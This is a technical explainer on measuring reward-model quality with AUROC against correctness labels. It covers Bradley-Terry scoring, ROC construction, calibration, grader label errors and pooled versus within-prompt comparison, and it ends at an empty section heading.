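# Evaluating reward models with AUROC against correctness labels

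## Reward models and the area under the ROC curve

A reward model takes a prompt and a completion, the text a language model writes in response, and outputs a single number that should rise with the completion's quality. Developers mainly use reward models to pick the best of several sampled completions or to train a language model to write completions that score well. Both uses depend on the scores reflecting quality. One way to test this is to score completions already labeled correct or incorrect and compute the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct completion scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counted as half.

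Radar engineers developed the ROC curve during the Second World War for detecting enemy objects, which is where its name comes from, and medicine later adopted it for judging diagnostic tests. It needs only a score and a yes-or-no label for each item. Here the reward model supplies the score, and a correctness label records whether the completion reaches the right result. The label may come from an answer key, a program that runs tests, or a person.

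### How a reward model gets its scores

Most reward models start as ordinary language models. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the standard construction, in which the developer adds a small linear layer that turns the model's internal representation of the last token into one number, the reward $r(x,y)$ for prompt $x$ and completion $y$. Each training example contains two completions to the same prompt, a preferred one, $y_c$ (for "chosen"), and a rejected one, $y_r$.

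To learn from such pairs, developers borrow the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of paired comparisons. It ties the probability that the chosen completion wins to the gap between the two scores:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training then minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all the pairs. For a single pair the loss is

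$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

If the two completions have equal scores, the probability is one half and the loss is about 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the chosen completion scores 2 higher than the other, and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 lower. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the whole procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

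Preferences can be based on correctness instead of taste. In *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models*, Nath, Slack and colleagues (2024) trained reward models for mathematics on pairs of solutions to the same problem, one with the right final answer and one with a wrong answer. They built 257,584 such pairs from 12,518 problems. Lambert still classes this kind of model as a Bradley–Terry reward model, since the loss is the same whatever the source of the preference. An outcome reward model instead learns from individual completions, each labelled correct or incorrect, and outputs a probability that the answer is right. An evaluator can compute AUROC for either kind of model, but only the outcome reward model's output is meant to be interpretable on its own.

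A Bradley–Terry score can't be interpreted on its own. Adding 5 to every score leaves the differences between scores unchanged, so the predicted preferences and the loss stay the same. Because training compares completions only within a prompt, the amount added can also vary from prompt to prompt. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) writes this as $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$, where $c$ can be any function of the prompt alone, and this preserves every comparison between two completions to the same prompt. So a score of 0 does not divide good completions from bad ones, and a score of 1.4 on one prompt need not indicate a better completion than 0.3 on another, which becomes a problem when an evaluator pools completions to many prompts. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes a similar point about domains. If no training comparison crosses from one domain, such as code, into another, the data provide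 no basis for comparing scores between the two.

Reward scores lack a dependable unit. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 1 corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1 that annotators prefer the higher-scoring completion, but those odds reflect both how much better the completion is and how consistently annotators noticed. When the labels never conflict, as when a correct answer always beats an incorrect one, a model that already orders every training pair correctly can reduce its loss further by multiplying all its scores by ten, so the spread of its scores depends on when the developer stops training. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves a stronger result for a variant in which the model also learns a variance for each completion. In that variant, preference data alone determine neither the level nor the scale of the rewards, so the paper adds constraints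 on individual completions at two fixed anchor points. The proof does not carry over to plain Bradley–Terry training, but there too, a score of 2.1 from one reward model is not comparable to a 2.1 from another.

What does survive all this is order, and AUROC uses nothing else.

### Building the curve

Suppose someone picks a threshold $\tau$ and accepts every completion that scores at or above it. Some of the accepted completions will be correct and some wrong. Two rates describe the result, and *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) gives them as plain counts:

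$$\text{TPR}(\tau) = \frac{\text{correct completions scoring at least } \tau}{\text{all correct completions}}, \qquad \text{FPR}(\tau) = \frac{\text{wrong completions scoring at least } \tau}{\text{all wrong completions}}.$$

TPR is the true positive rate and FPR is the false positive rate. Both are low when the threshold is strict and rise as it is loosened. With a useful score, TPR rises first.

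The ROC curve shows the trade-off between true and false positives across all thresholds, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. When the threshold is above every score, no completion passes and both rates are zero. As the threshold drops past one completion after another, each correct completion that passes moves the curve one step up, and each wrong one moves it one step to the right. The curve reaches the top right corner when every completion has passed.

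Here is a small case to do by hand. A language model writes eight completions to one problem, four of them correct. The reward model gives the correct ones 2.1, 1.4, 0.3 and −0.2, and the wrong ones 1.0, 0.1, −0.5 and −1.2. Lowering the threshold produces these points:

| Threshold | Completion that now passes | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 2.1 | none | 0 | 0 |
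| 2.1 | correct | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1.4 | correct | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1.0 | wrong | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | correct | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | wrong | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| −0.2 | correct | 1 | 0.50 |
| −0.5 | wrong | 1 | 0.75 |
| −1.2 | wrong | 1 | 1 |

The ROC curve is a staircase in which each of the four wrong completions creates a column 0.25 wide. The column heights, from left to right, are 0.50, 0.75, 1 and 1. They sum to 3.25, so the area under the curve is 0.25 × 3.25 = 0.8125.

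### The same number by counting

Each column's height is the share of correct completions that score higher than one particular wrong completion. The first column is for the wrong completion that scored 1.0, and its height is 0.50 because two of the four correct completions score higher. The second is for the wrong completion that scored 0.1, and its height is 0.75 because three of the four score higher. The area is the average of these shares over the wrong completions, which equals the share of all correct–wrong pairs in which the correct completion scores higher.

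Counting the pairs directly confirms it. There are 4 × 4 = 16. The correct completion at 2.1 beats all four wrong ones, and so does the one at 1.4. The one at 0.3 loses to 1.0 and beats the other three. The one at −0.2 beats only −0.5 and −1.2. That makes 4 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 13 wins, and 13/16 is 0.8125. In symbols, with $n_c$ correct completions scoring $s_i$ and $n_w$ wrong ones scoring $s_j$,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_c\, n_w} \sum_{i\ \text{correct}} \ \sum_{j\ \text{wrong}} \Big( \mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i = s_j] \Big),$$

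where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if not.

Counting pairs gets slow on large sets. With 5,000 completions of each kind there are 25 million pairs, whereas sorting 10,000 numbers takes no time at all, so there is a shortcut through ranks. Give the lowest score rank 1 and the highest rank 8. The correct completions then hold ranks 8, 7, 5 and 3, which sum to 23. A completion's rank is the number of completions at or below it, and that number includes other correct completions as well as the completion itself. Those unwanted counts always come to 1 + 2 + … + $n_c$, here 10. Taking 10 from 23 leaves 13, the number of wins, and dividing by 16 gives 0.8125 once more:

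$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{R_c - n_c(n_c+1)/2}{n_c\, n_w},$$

with $R_c$ the sum of the ranks of the correct completions. Statisticians know the numerator as the Mann–Whitney $U$ statistic, which they use to test whether two groups of measurements differ.

Counting a tie as half a win, as the formula does, is the rule that keeps all three methods in agreement. Suppose the wrong completion at 0.1 had scored 0.3, the same as a correct one. One win becomes half a win, so the count falls to 12.5 and the area to about 0.781. On the plot, the threshold passes both completions together, so the curve rises diagonally across that column instead of stepping. The column's average height falls from 0.75 to 0.625, which again gives an area of about 0.781. In the rank formula, the tied completions share ranks 4 and 5, so each gets 4.5, and the result is the same.

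*Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (2026) includes the half-weight term for ties, while *STEP* (2026), a work on predicting whether a language model's answers are correct, gives only the strict inequality. The two definitions agree when scores almost never tie, but differ when scores are coarse. For example, a scorer that gave every completion the same number would get 0.5 under the full definition and 0 under the strict one.

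*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) uses an extremely coarse signal, which takes only two values depending on whether the language model reproduces an answer when it tries again. Such a signal has only one threshold worth plotting. If correct answers get the higher value at a rate $r_C$ and wrong answers at a rate $r_W$, the area under the curve is $(1 + r_C - r_W)/2$. For example, if the rates were 80% and 40%, the area would be 0.7, and 44% of the pairs of correct and wrong answers would be ties. Single-digit grades from a language model are finer than this two-valued signal but coarser than a reward model's scores.

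### What the values mean

An AUROC of 1 means that every correct completion scores higher than every wrong one. The curve runs straight up the left side and then along the top, forming what *LxCIM* (2025) describes as a square. Some threshold then separates the two groups without error, but that threshold can't be determined from the area alone. Random scores produce an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and their curve runs along the diagonal.

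Intermediate values are easiest to read literally, as the share of pairs in the right order. At 0.8125, someone who repeatedly drew one correct and one wrong completion from the eight would find the correct one scored higher about four times in five. Nath and colleagues report that their changed training method raised AUROC on mathematics problems by up to 0.09 over standard preference training. This means that up to nine more pairs in every hundred were in the right order, not that nine more problems were solved or that accuracy in the usual sense rose by nine points.

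AUROC resembles accuracy on preference pairs, which reward-model researchers often report. To measure preference accuracy, the evaluator takes a fixed list of pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected completion, and counts how often the chosen one scores higher. Nath and colleagues use it on conversations about being helpful and harmless, where their two models reach 68.2% and 70.5%. AUROC uses the same arithmetic but compares every correct completion with every incorrect one instead of using a fixed list of pairs.

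*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* gives the range of AUROC as 0.5 to 1. That range covers the useful scores, but AUROC can be as low as 0. Values below 0.5 mean that wrong completions tend to score higher than correct ones. Reversing the sign of every score turns an area $A$ into $1 - A$, so the eight completions above would go from 0.8125 to 0.1875. A flipped label or a flipped sign in the code is the natural first explanation for such a low value, though with few completions it may be due to chance. If neither explains it, the reward model has learned to reward something that wrong completions have more of, and reversing the scores would be a poor fix because nobody would know what the reversed scores measured.

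Scores can carry information about correctness even when the AUROC is 0.5. For example, if the correct completions all score near zero, while half the wrong ones score far above and half far below, then exactly half the pairs are ranked correctly and the AUROC is 0.5. Yet anyone who saw the scores could pick out the correct completions. AUROC measures whether a higher score means a completion is more likely to be correct. That is the appropriate test for a reward model because everyone who uses one favors high-scoring completions.

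### Changes that leave the area alone

*Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* notes that increasing transformations of a score leave the ROC curve unchanged. The pair-counting formula uses the scores only in comparisons, so multiplying the eight scores by ten, adding a hundred to them, or applying $\sigma$ leaves the same 13 pairs correctly ordered. This makes AUROC suitable for reward models, whose zero and unit mean little. An evaluator can compare two models' areas even when their score ranges are very different.

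The transformation has to keep different scores different, and it has to be the same for all the completions. Rounding the eight scores down to whole numbers fails the first condition because it turns some wins into ties, which lowers the count from 13 to 11.5 and the area to about 0.719. Adding a separate constant for each prompt fails the second condition. It preserves the order within each prompt but can change the order in a set that mixes prompts.

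AUROC also doesn't depend on the share of completions that are correct. Each rate divides by the size of its own group, so enlarging one group without changing its distribution of scores leaves the curve unchanged. If each of the four wrong completions appeared ten times, there would be 130 wins in 160 pairs, and the AUROC would still be 0.8125. But the share of correct completions among those accepted above a threshold would change a lot. At a threshold of 0.3, the original set yields three correct completions and one wrong one, so 75% are correct. With the copies, it yields three correct and ten wrong, so 23% are correct.

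AUROC can be high even when correct completions are rare and most high-scoring completions are wrong. Researchers concerned about this often add a precision–recall curve, which plots precision (the share of completions above the score threshold that are correct) against recall (the true positive rate). *STEP* reports the area under two such curves, one for finding correct predictions and one for finding errors, because the language models on its benchmarks are right 60% to 90% of the time, so errors are the smaller group.

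AUROC is by definition independent of the share of correct completions, but when there are only a handful of wrong completions, each one moves the estimate a long way. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), a test of AI models on medical examination questions and case descriptions, therefore reports AUROC only where a model gave at least five correct and five incorrect answers. Two strong models made so few errors on one set of questions that the paper reports no AUROC for them on that set. The copying trick also holds the scores fixed, which real changes rarely do. A harder set of problems lowers the share of correct completions and usually brings in different kinds of mistake, some more convincing than the old ones, which can shift the area.

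### Ranking without calibration

A score is calibrated if it matches the probability that a completion is correct, so that about 70% of completions scoring 0.7 are correct. AUROC cannot detect whether scores are calibrated, because an increasing transformation of the scores can destroy their calibration without changing the ROC curve.

Adding 5 to each of the eight completions' scores and applying $\sigma$ gives values that are all above 0.97. Anyone who read these as probabilities of correctness would trust all eight completions, although four are wrong. The AUROC is still 0.8125. Conversely, a scorer that gives 0.5 to each of the eight is perfectly calibrated, because half of them are correct, but its AUROC is 0.5.

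Real systems show the first pattern too. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* found that, on its medical questions, a model called Microsoft-Decision-1 told correct answers from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.811. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probability and actual accuracy, was 0.331, which is severe overconfidence. These figures describe the probability the model gave its selected answer, not a reward score, so they illustrate the pattern but don't measure how common it is among reward models.

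There is no reason to expect the individual scores of a Bradley–Terry reward model to be calibrated. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that a single score has no intrinsic probabilistic meaning, because training supervises only the gaps between scores. Applying $\sigma$ to a gap gives the predicted probability that one completion is preferred to another, but applying it to one score gives a number between 0 and 1 that has no such interpretation. For uses that need real probabilities, such as deciding whether an answer is safe enough to release, the guide recommends adding a calibration step that converts scores into probabilities. If the conversion is strictly increasing and the same for every completion, it preserves the ranking, so AUROC neither improves nor worsens.

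Someone picking the best of several completions to one prompt needs only their order, but setting a fixed cut-off for publishing an answer requires knowing what a score at that cut-off implies, which AUROC doesn't show.

### Two different things called partial

AUROC gives equal weight to every part of the curve, including parts where nobody would set a threshold. A filter that let through 80% of wrong completions would be useless for most purposes, yet false positive rates from 80% to 100% count as much toward the area as those from 0% to 20%. Two reward models whose curves cross can therefore have the same AUROC even though one is much better at strict thresholds and the other at lax ones.

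Statisticians deal with this by measuring the area under only part of the curve. The partial area, or pAUC, usually covers false positive rates from zero up to some limit $f$:

$$\text{pAUC}(f) = \int_0^{f} \text{TPR}(\alpha)\, d\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the false positive rate. For the eight completions and a limit of 0.25, only the first column counts. Its area is 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125, out of a possible 0.25. Since the raw value depends on the limit, analysts often rescale it so that the diagonal gets 0.5 and a perfect curve gets 1, and on that scale the example comes to about 0.71. This is lower than the full 0.8125 because one wrong completion, the one at 1.0, sits high in the ranking. The choice of limit is a judgement about which errors are tolerable, and when two curves cross, a small change in it can reverse which model looks better.

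Reward-model researchers also use the word "partial" in an unrelated sense. Nath and colleagues cut each completion off at every tenth percentile of its length, scored each resulting prefix (the text before the cut), and called the results "partial AUROC scores". These are areas under the full ROC curve, over all false positive rates from 0 to 1, calculated from the scores of partial completions and the labels of the finished ones. "Prefix AUROC" is a clearer name.

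The terminology in scikit-learn makes it easy to confuse partial AUC with prefix AUROC. Nath and colleagues computed their figures with this widely used Python package, whose *roc_auc_score* function has an option, `max_fpr`, that returns the "standardized partial AUC". Someone trying to reproduce the reward-model result could set that option to 0.1 and believe they had evaluated the first tenth of each completion. They would have evaluated the finished completions instead, using only thresholds that accept at most a tenth of the wrong ones. To get prefix AUROC, they would have to shorten the text before scoring it and leave `max_fpr` unset.

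## Labelling completions as correct or wrong

The AUROC calculation treats every correctness label as true. But the grader (whatever assigns the labels) can be wrong, and its mistakes can change a reward model's AUROC even when the model's scores stay the same.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces a reward-model benchmark called PPE. Its completions come from four language models of that year, answering prompts from five existing tests. MATH contains mathematics problems, MMLU-Pro and GPQA contain multiple-choice questions, MBPP-Plus asks for short Python programs, and IFEval tests whether a completion follows explicit instructions. Each test has its own automatic check, which Frick and colleagues kept with some repairs. They avoided human experts and model graders because the preferences of either might affect the labels.

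### Matching a final answer

For mathematics, the usual grader finds the final answer in the completion and compares it with an answer key. It can fail at either step. The prompt normally includes an instruction to put the answer in a marked box, and a strict grader will label a completion wrong if the right number appears only in the last sentence, outside the box.

Toshniwal, Moshkov and colleagues (2024), in *OpenMathInstruct-1*, supplied the labels that Nath and colleagues used for their AUROC figures. When Toshniwal and colleagues graded the published outputs of another system, ToRA, with their own script, the accuracies were 2–3% lower than reported, so some completions evidently received different labels in the two gradings. They suspected that ToRA's developers had used extra rules to find answers in badly formatted completions. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*,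 a review of 58 studies of automatic graders, report that the choice of answer-extraction method alone can change MATH accuracy by up to 10 points.

The comparison step fails when the same answer can be written in several ways. *TinyV* (2025) lists many such differences in notation and notes that a grader may reject "f(x)=2x" simply because the key has spaces in it. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), the key is 448/15625 and the completion gives 0.028672. The two are exactly equal, but a grader that compares text marks the completion wrong.

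Symbolic comparison fixes many of these cases. For MATH, Frick and colleagues converted each answer to a mathematical expression and used a solver to test whether it equalled the key, so that 1¾ matched 7/4. But the software must first parse the answer, and according to the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), a symbolic grader called Math-Verify can still make mistakes on unusual formatting and on problems with several answers. Numerical tolerances cause graders to accept wrong answers instead of rejecting correct ones. Gupta and Joshi describe one grader that accepts answers off by one whenever the key is 10,000 or larger.

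Rule-based graders mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them on mathematics completions. The graders' precision was above 99%, so almost every answer they accepted was correct. Their recall averaged 86%, so they rejected 14% of the correct answers, and it fell to 78% on a harder set of problems. Recall also fell when stronger language models wrote the completions, because those models solved problems whose answers were harder to compare.

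These figures are specific to the software and settings used. Gupta and Joshi report an audit in which four grader configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten answers, all mathematically equal to the answer key. Reporting only that a symbolic checker was used is therefore not enough for others to reproduce a set of labels.

The key itself may also be wrong or incomplete. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which 16.4% of a model's supposedly wrong answers were correct, but had been marked wrong because the key was incomplete or the comparison had failed. A wrong key is especially damaging because it affects every completion to that prompt. All the right completions get the label "wrong", and any completion that makes the same mistake as the key gets the label "correct".

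### Multiple-choice keys and unit tests

Multiple-choice answers are easier to compare. PPE prompts the language model to finish with the letter of its chosen option, and a program checks that letter against the answer key. But a completion can be right by luck. GPQA has four options, so guessing succeeds a quarter of the time. Frick and colleagues dropped prompts on which fewer than 10% of completions were right, partly to exclude lucky guesses. However, a model guessing among four options would get about 8 of its 32 completions right, so the prompt would easily pass the filter.

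For code, the grader runs the program on test inputs and checks the outputs. A program that fails only on untested inputs gets the label "correct". Gupta and Joshi report that using 80 times as many tests for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, lowered measured pass rates by up to 19.3–28.9%.

More tests don't always produce better labels. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, 15.3% of the samples that failed an extended set of tests had passed the original tests for MBPP, the dataset on which MBPP-Plus is based. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong. A test can reject a correct program by checking for behaviour that isn't in the instructions.

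Frick and colleagues found ambiguous instructions in MBPP-Plus, so they clarified the tasks by including the standard MBPP tests in the prompt as examples. They graded the programs on the remaining MBPP-Plus tests. Because the language model did not see these tests, they catch programs that handle only the examples.

PPE also changed the prompts to ask for step-by-step reasoning on most tests, and to tell the models on IFEval that following every instruction was extremely important. Some models wrote nearly identical programs for MBPP-Plus, so its prompt also asked for comments explaining each part of the code. Comments don't affect whether a program passes its tests, but they can affect the reward model's score. PPE's results for code therefore apply to commented programs, and a reward model might rank uncommented ones differently.

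### People and model graders

Proofs and open-ended explanations often have no short answer to match, so someone has to read them. Experts can follow an unusual argument and recognise an answer in any notation, but they are slow and expensive, and they make mistakes. Gupta and Joshi estimate that about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a well-known collection of human judgements on individual steps of mathematical solutions.

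A cheaper option is to give a language model the question, the reference answer and the completion's answer, and ask whether the two answers agree. Such a grader can match 3 hours with 180 minutes without a rule written for it. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o this way to produce the labels they used to evaluate other graders. They compared its labels with human judgements on 1,000 examples and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.93. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and a value of 1 means perfect agreement.

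Other model graders do much worse. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* reports that a model grader wrongly rejected 81 of 500 completions to MATH problems and wrongly accepted 168. One completion it accepted had miscopied the sum in the question and then printed empty answer boxes. A rule-based grader wrongly rejected 52 of the same completions and wrongly accepted none.

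*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) also found grading errors on empty answers. It tested gpt-oss-20b as a grader on invented cases with known labels, including exact answers, answers off by one, answers with stray punctuation and blanks. The grader made three errors, all on blanks. Testing a grader this way takes little effort, and a program can mark blank answers wrong before they reach the model grader.

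Huang and colleagues got better results by combining the two kinds of grader. A rule-based grader went first, and a model grader checked only the answers it had rejected. This raised recall by about 3 points and kept precision above 98%. The second stage is hard because the rule-based grader has already accepted the easy matches. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the general-purpose models they tried at that stage, averaged 0.79 precision and 0.59 recall. These were small models from 2025, and larger ones may do better, but Gupta and Joshi's later review finds that model graders lean towards accepting answers.

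Graders can instead be too strict when they judge proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes model graders that reject valid proofs for skipping routine steps or for using a different but equivalent definition. In one example, a grader rejected a proof for using closed intervals instead of open ones in a construction, although both give the same result.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A completion can reach the right answer through two errors that cancel out, or by a method that works only for the numbers in the question. A grader that checks only the final answer labels it correct. That label is accurate as a record of whether the completion reaches the right result, but inaccurate if the evaluator wants to know whether the reward model recognises sound reasoning.

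Toshniwal and colleagues kept solutions that reached the reference answer and did not try to remove those with flawed reasoning. They report, only anecdotally, that such solutions are rare. But when they showed the language model a worked solution and asked it to write a version in code, many of its programs simply printed the answer from that solution. These programs were hard to filter out because they copied the answer in so many ways, so the researchers replaced the intermediate and final numbers in the worked solutions with symbols.

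Solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning are labelled "correct", so a reward model that gives them low scores has its AUROC reduced. A reward model that scores only the final answer avoids this penalty. When two reward models have similar AUROCs on such labels, the one that is better at detecting bad reasoning may therefore have the lower value.

### What label errors do to AUROC

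Let $A$ be the AUROC that perfect labels would give. Suppose a share $a$ of the "correct" labels and a share $b$ of the "wrong" labels are mistaken, and that the mistakes have nothing to do with the reward model's scores. Drawing one completion from each labelled group then gives four possibilities:

| Labelled "correct", really | Labelled "wrong", really | Share of pairs | Chance that the first scores higher |
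|---|---|---|---|
| correct | wrong | $(1-a)(1-b)$ | $A$ |
| correct | correct | $(1-a)b$ | 1/2 |
| wrong | wrong | $a(1-b)$ | 1/2 |
| wrong | correct | $ab$ | $1-A$ |

The middle two rows get one half because both completions come from the same true group, so neither is favoured (ties count as half, as before). Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

$$\text{observed AUROC} = (1-a-b)\,A + \frac{a+b}{2}.$$

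With a true AUROC of 0.90, $a = 0.10$ and $b = 0.05$, the observed value is 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.075 = 0.84. Errors of this kind move the observed value towards 0.5. If $a + b$ is below 1, they shrink the gap between two reward models evaluated on the same labels but do not change which has the higher AUROC. With these values of $a$ and $b$, a true difference of 0.04 would be observed as 0.034.

Published error rates usually need converting before they go into the formula. One minus a grader's precision is $a$, but one minus its recall is not $b$. Recall describes the truly right completions, whereas $b$ describes the completions labelled "wrong". If $p$ is the share of completions that are truly right, $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall, then

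$$b = \frac{p(1-R)}{1 - pR/P}.$$

The numerator is the share of all completions that are correct but rejected by the grader, and the denominator is the share of all completions that the grader rejects. The table below uses a true AUROC of 0.90 and a grader with 99% precision and 86% recall, close to what Huang and colleagues measured for rule-based graders.

| Completions truly right | "Wrong" labels that are mistaken ($b$) | Observed AUROC |
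|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 0.88 |
| 50% | 12% | 0.85 |
| 80% | 37% | 0.75 |

With this grader, AUROC depends heavily on the share of completions that are right, which it would not do if the labels were perfect. When a strong language model gets most problems right, few completions are truly wrong, so the wrongly rejected ones make up a large part of the "wrong" group. An evaluator who moved from a weak language model to a strong one could see AUROC fall from 0.88 to 0.75 and blame the reward model, even though the grader caused the whole drop. The last row is also plausible, since Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct, and that percentage is $b$.

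The model grader that wrongly accepted 168 of 500 completions and wrongly rejected 81 is an extreme case. Under the assumption most favourable to it, about 208 of the 500 were truly right. It would then have labelled 295 "correct", 168 of them mistakenly, and 205 "wrong", 81 of them mistakenly, so $a$ would be about 0.57 and $b$ about 0.40. Under the formula, even a perfect reward model would get an AUROC of only about 0.52 on those labels.

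### When the grader and the reward model share mistakes

The formula assumes that label errors are unrelated to the scores. If the grader and the reward model are wrong about the same completions, label errors can raise AUROC instead.

The eight completions in the previous section gave an AUROC of 0.8125. A grader might accept the wrong completion that scored 1.0, perhaps because it is confidently written, and reject the correct one that scored −0.2, perhaps because its notation is odd. The completions labelled correct would then have scores of 2.1, 1.4, 1.0 and 0.3, and those labelled wrong would have scores of 0.1, −0.2, −0.5 and −1.2. Every score in the first group is higher than every score in the second, so the AUROC would rise to 1. If the grader had instead mislabelled one randomly chosen completion from each group, the AUROC would have averaged about 0.66.

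The reward model and the test labels are most likely to share mistakes when the same sort of grader labelled the model's training data. If that grader rejects decimals where the key has a fraction, some correct decimal answers will be marked as the worse of a training pair. The reward model can then learn to give decimals low scores, which will raise its AUROC on a test set labelled by the same rules. Nath and colleagues used final-answer labels for both training and testing, which makes shared mistakes possible but doesn't show that there were any.

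A model grader may also share mistakes with the reward model because both are usually built from language models and may favour the same features in a completion. Taking a majority vote among several model graders helps less than one would expect. Gupta and Joshi cite a result that nine leading model graders provide only about two votes' worth of independent information, because they tend to be wrong on the same items.

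### Checking the labels by hand

The most useful completions to check are the "wrong" ones that scored highest and the "correct" ones that scored lowest, because labelling errors there affect AUROC the most. With 100 completions in each group, one right answer labelled "wrong" that outscores everything else loses 100 of the 10,000 pairs, which lowers AUROC by 0.01. The person checking should see neither the score nor the existing label. If most of the top-scoring "wrong" completions turn out to be right, the grader needs to be fixed before anyone draws conclusions about the reward model. If they really are wrong, they show what kind of mistake the reward model scores too highly.

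Checking only the disagreements misses the mistakes that the grader and the reward model share. In the example with an AUROC of 1, the highest-scoring "wrong" completion, at 0.1, really is wrong, and the lowest-scoring "correct" one, at 0.3, really is correct, so the evaluator would miss both mislabelled completions. The evaluator should therefore also mark a random sample from each group to estimate $a$ and $b$. These estimates will be rough, because 5 mistakes in 100 labels are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 11%.

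Correcting labels only where they disagree with the reward model's scores will nearly always raise AUROC, even if the model is poor, because it removes only errors that lowered the AUROC. An evaluator who does this should also report the AUROC from before the corrections. It is better to fix the fault in the grader and relabel every completion.

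## Comparing completions within a prompt or across prompts

Pooled AUROC compares every correct completion with every wrong one, across all prompts. Within-prompt AUROC compares only completions to the same prompt, then averages the results over prompts. The two values can differ widely. Answers to easy questions are usually correct, so a score that tracks only the ease of the question will rank many correct answers above wrong answers to other questions.

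### What goes into a pooled area

Let prompt $q$ have $c_q$ correct completions and $w_q$ wrong ones, with totals $n_c$ and $n_w$ over all prompts. The pooled set has $n_c n_w$ correct–wrong pairs, and in $\sum_q c_q w_q$ of them both completions answer the same prompt. Pooled AUROC is therefore a weighted average:

$$A_{\text{pooled}} = \pi\, A_{\text{same}} + (1-\pi)\, A_{\text{diff}}, \qquad \pi = \frac{\sum_q c_q w_q}{n_c\, n_w}.$$

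Here $A_{\text{same}}$ is the share of same-prompt pairs in the right order, $A_{\text{diff}}$ is the share of different-prompt pairs in the right order, and ties count as half in both.

An example with two prompts shows how much the weights matter. The easy prompt has nine correct completions and one wrong one, and the hard prompt has one correct and nine wrong. An "ease-only" reward model scores every completion 1 on the easy prompt and 0 on the hard prompt. A "shifted" reward model ranks the correct completions above the wrong ones within each prompt, but scores every completion on the hard prompt higher than any on the easy prompt.

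| Correct completion from | Wrong completion from | Pairs | Wins, ease-only model | Wins, shifted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| easy prompt | easy prompt | 9 | 4.5 | 9 |
| hard prompt | hard prompt | 9 | 4.5 | 9 |
| easy prompt | hard prompt | 81 | 81 | 0 |
| hard prompt | easy prompt | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **All pairs** | | **100** | **90** | **19** |

The ease-only model has a pooled AUROC of 0.90 and a within-prompt AUROC of 0.50. The shifted model has 0.19 pooled and 1.00 within prompts. Someone who wants to pick the best completion for each prompt needs the shifted model, but if they compared pooled AUROCs they would choose the ease-only model, which is no better than chance at this task.

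This gets worse as the number of prompts grows. When every prompt has the same number of completions, $\pi$ can't exceed one divided by the number of prompts. With 500 prompts, at most 0.2% of the pairs share a prompt, so a reward model's ability to rank answers to the same prompt has almost no direct effect on the pooled AUROC.

It is possible to work out how high a pooled AUROC ease alone can produce. If each prompt has the same number of completions and $p_q$ is the share that are correct, a reward model that ranks prompts perfectly by ease and ignores the completions gets

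$$A_{\text{ease}} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{D}{4\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)},$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the $p_q$ and $D$ is the average absolute difference between the $p_q$ of two prompts drawn at random, with replacement. In the two-prompt example $D$ is 0.4 and $\bar p$ is 0.5, which gives 0.90 again. If the shares ran evenly from 0 to 1, $D$ would be one third and the area about 0.83. Many published AUROCs for reward models are lower than that.

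### The level that training leaves free

Pairwise training does not rule out the shifted model, even though it looks contrived. Adding an amount $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt changes neither the loss nor the order within a prompt, so within-prompt AUROC stays the same, but pooled AUROC can change a lot. Lowering the shifted model's ten scores on the hard prompt below every score on the easy one puts 81 misordered pairs in the right order and one correctly ordered pair in the wrong order, which raises pooled AUROC from 0.19 to 0.99. A smaller adjustment that puts all ten correct completions above all ten wrong ones would give 1.00. These three versions of the model have the same training loss and would pick the same completion for every prompt.

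In a real reward model one network computes all the scores, so $c(x)$ can't vary arbitrarily from prompt to prompt. It may depend on the prompt's topic or length, and it may happen to be higher for easier prompts, but the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't require that. An outcome reward model, which learns from individual completions, can lower its loss by scoring completions of easy prompts higher. Pooled AUROC will therefore tend to favour an outcome reward model over a Bradley–Terry model that is just as good at ranking answers to the same question.

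### One completion per problem

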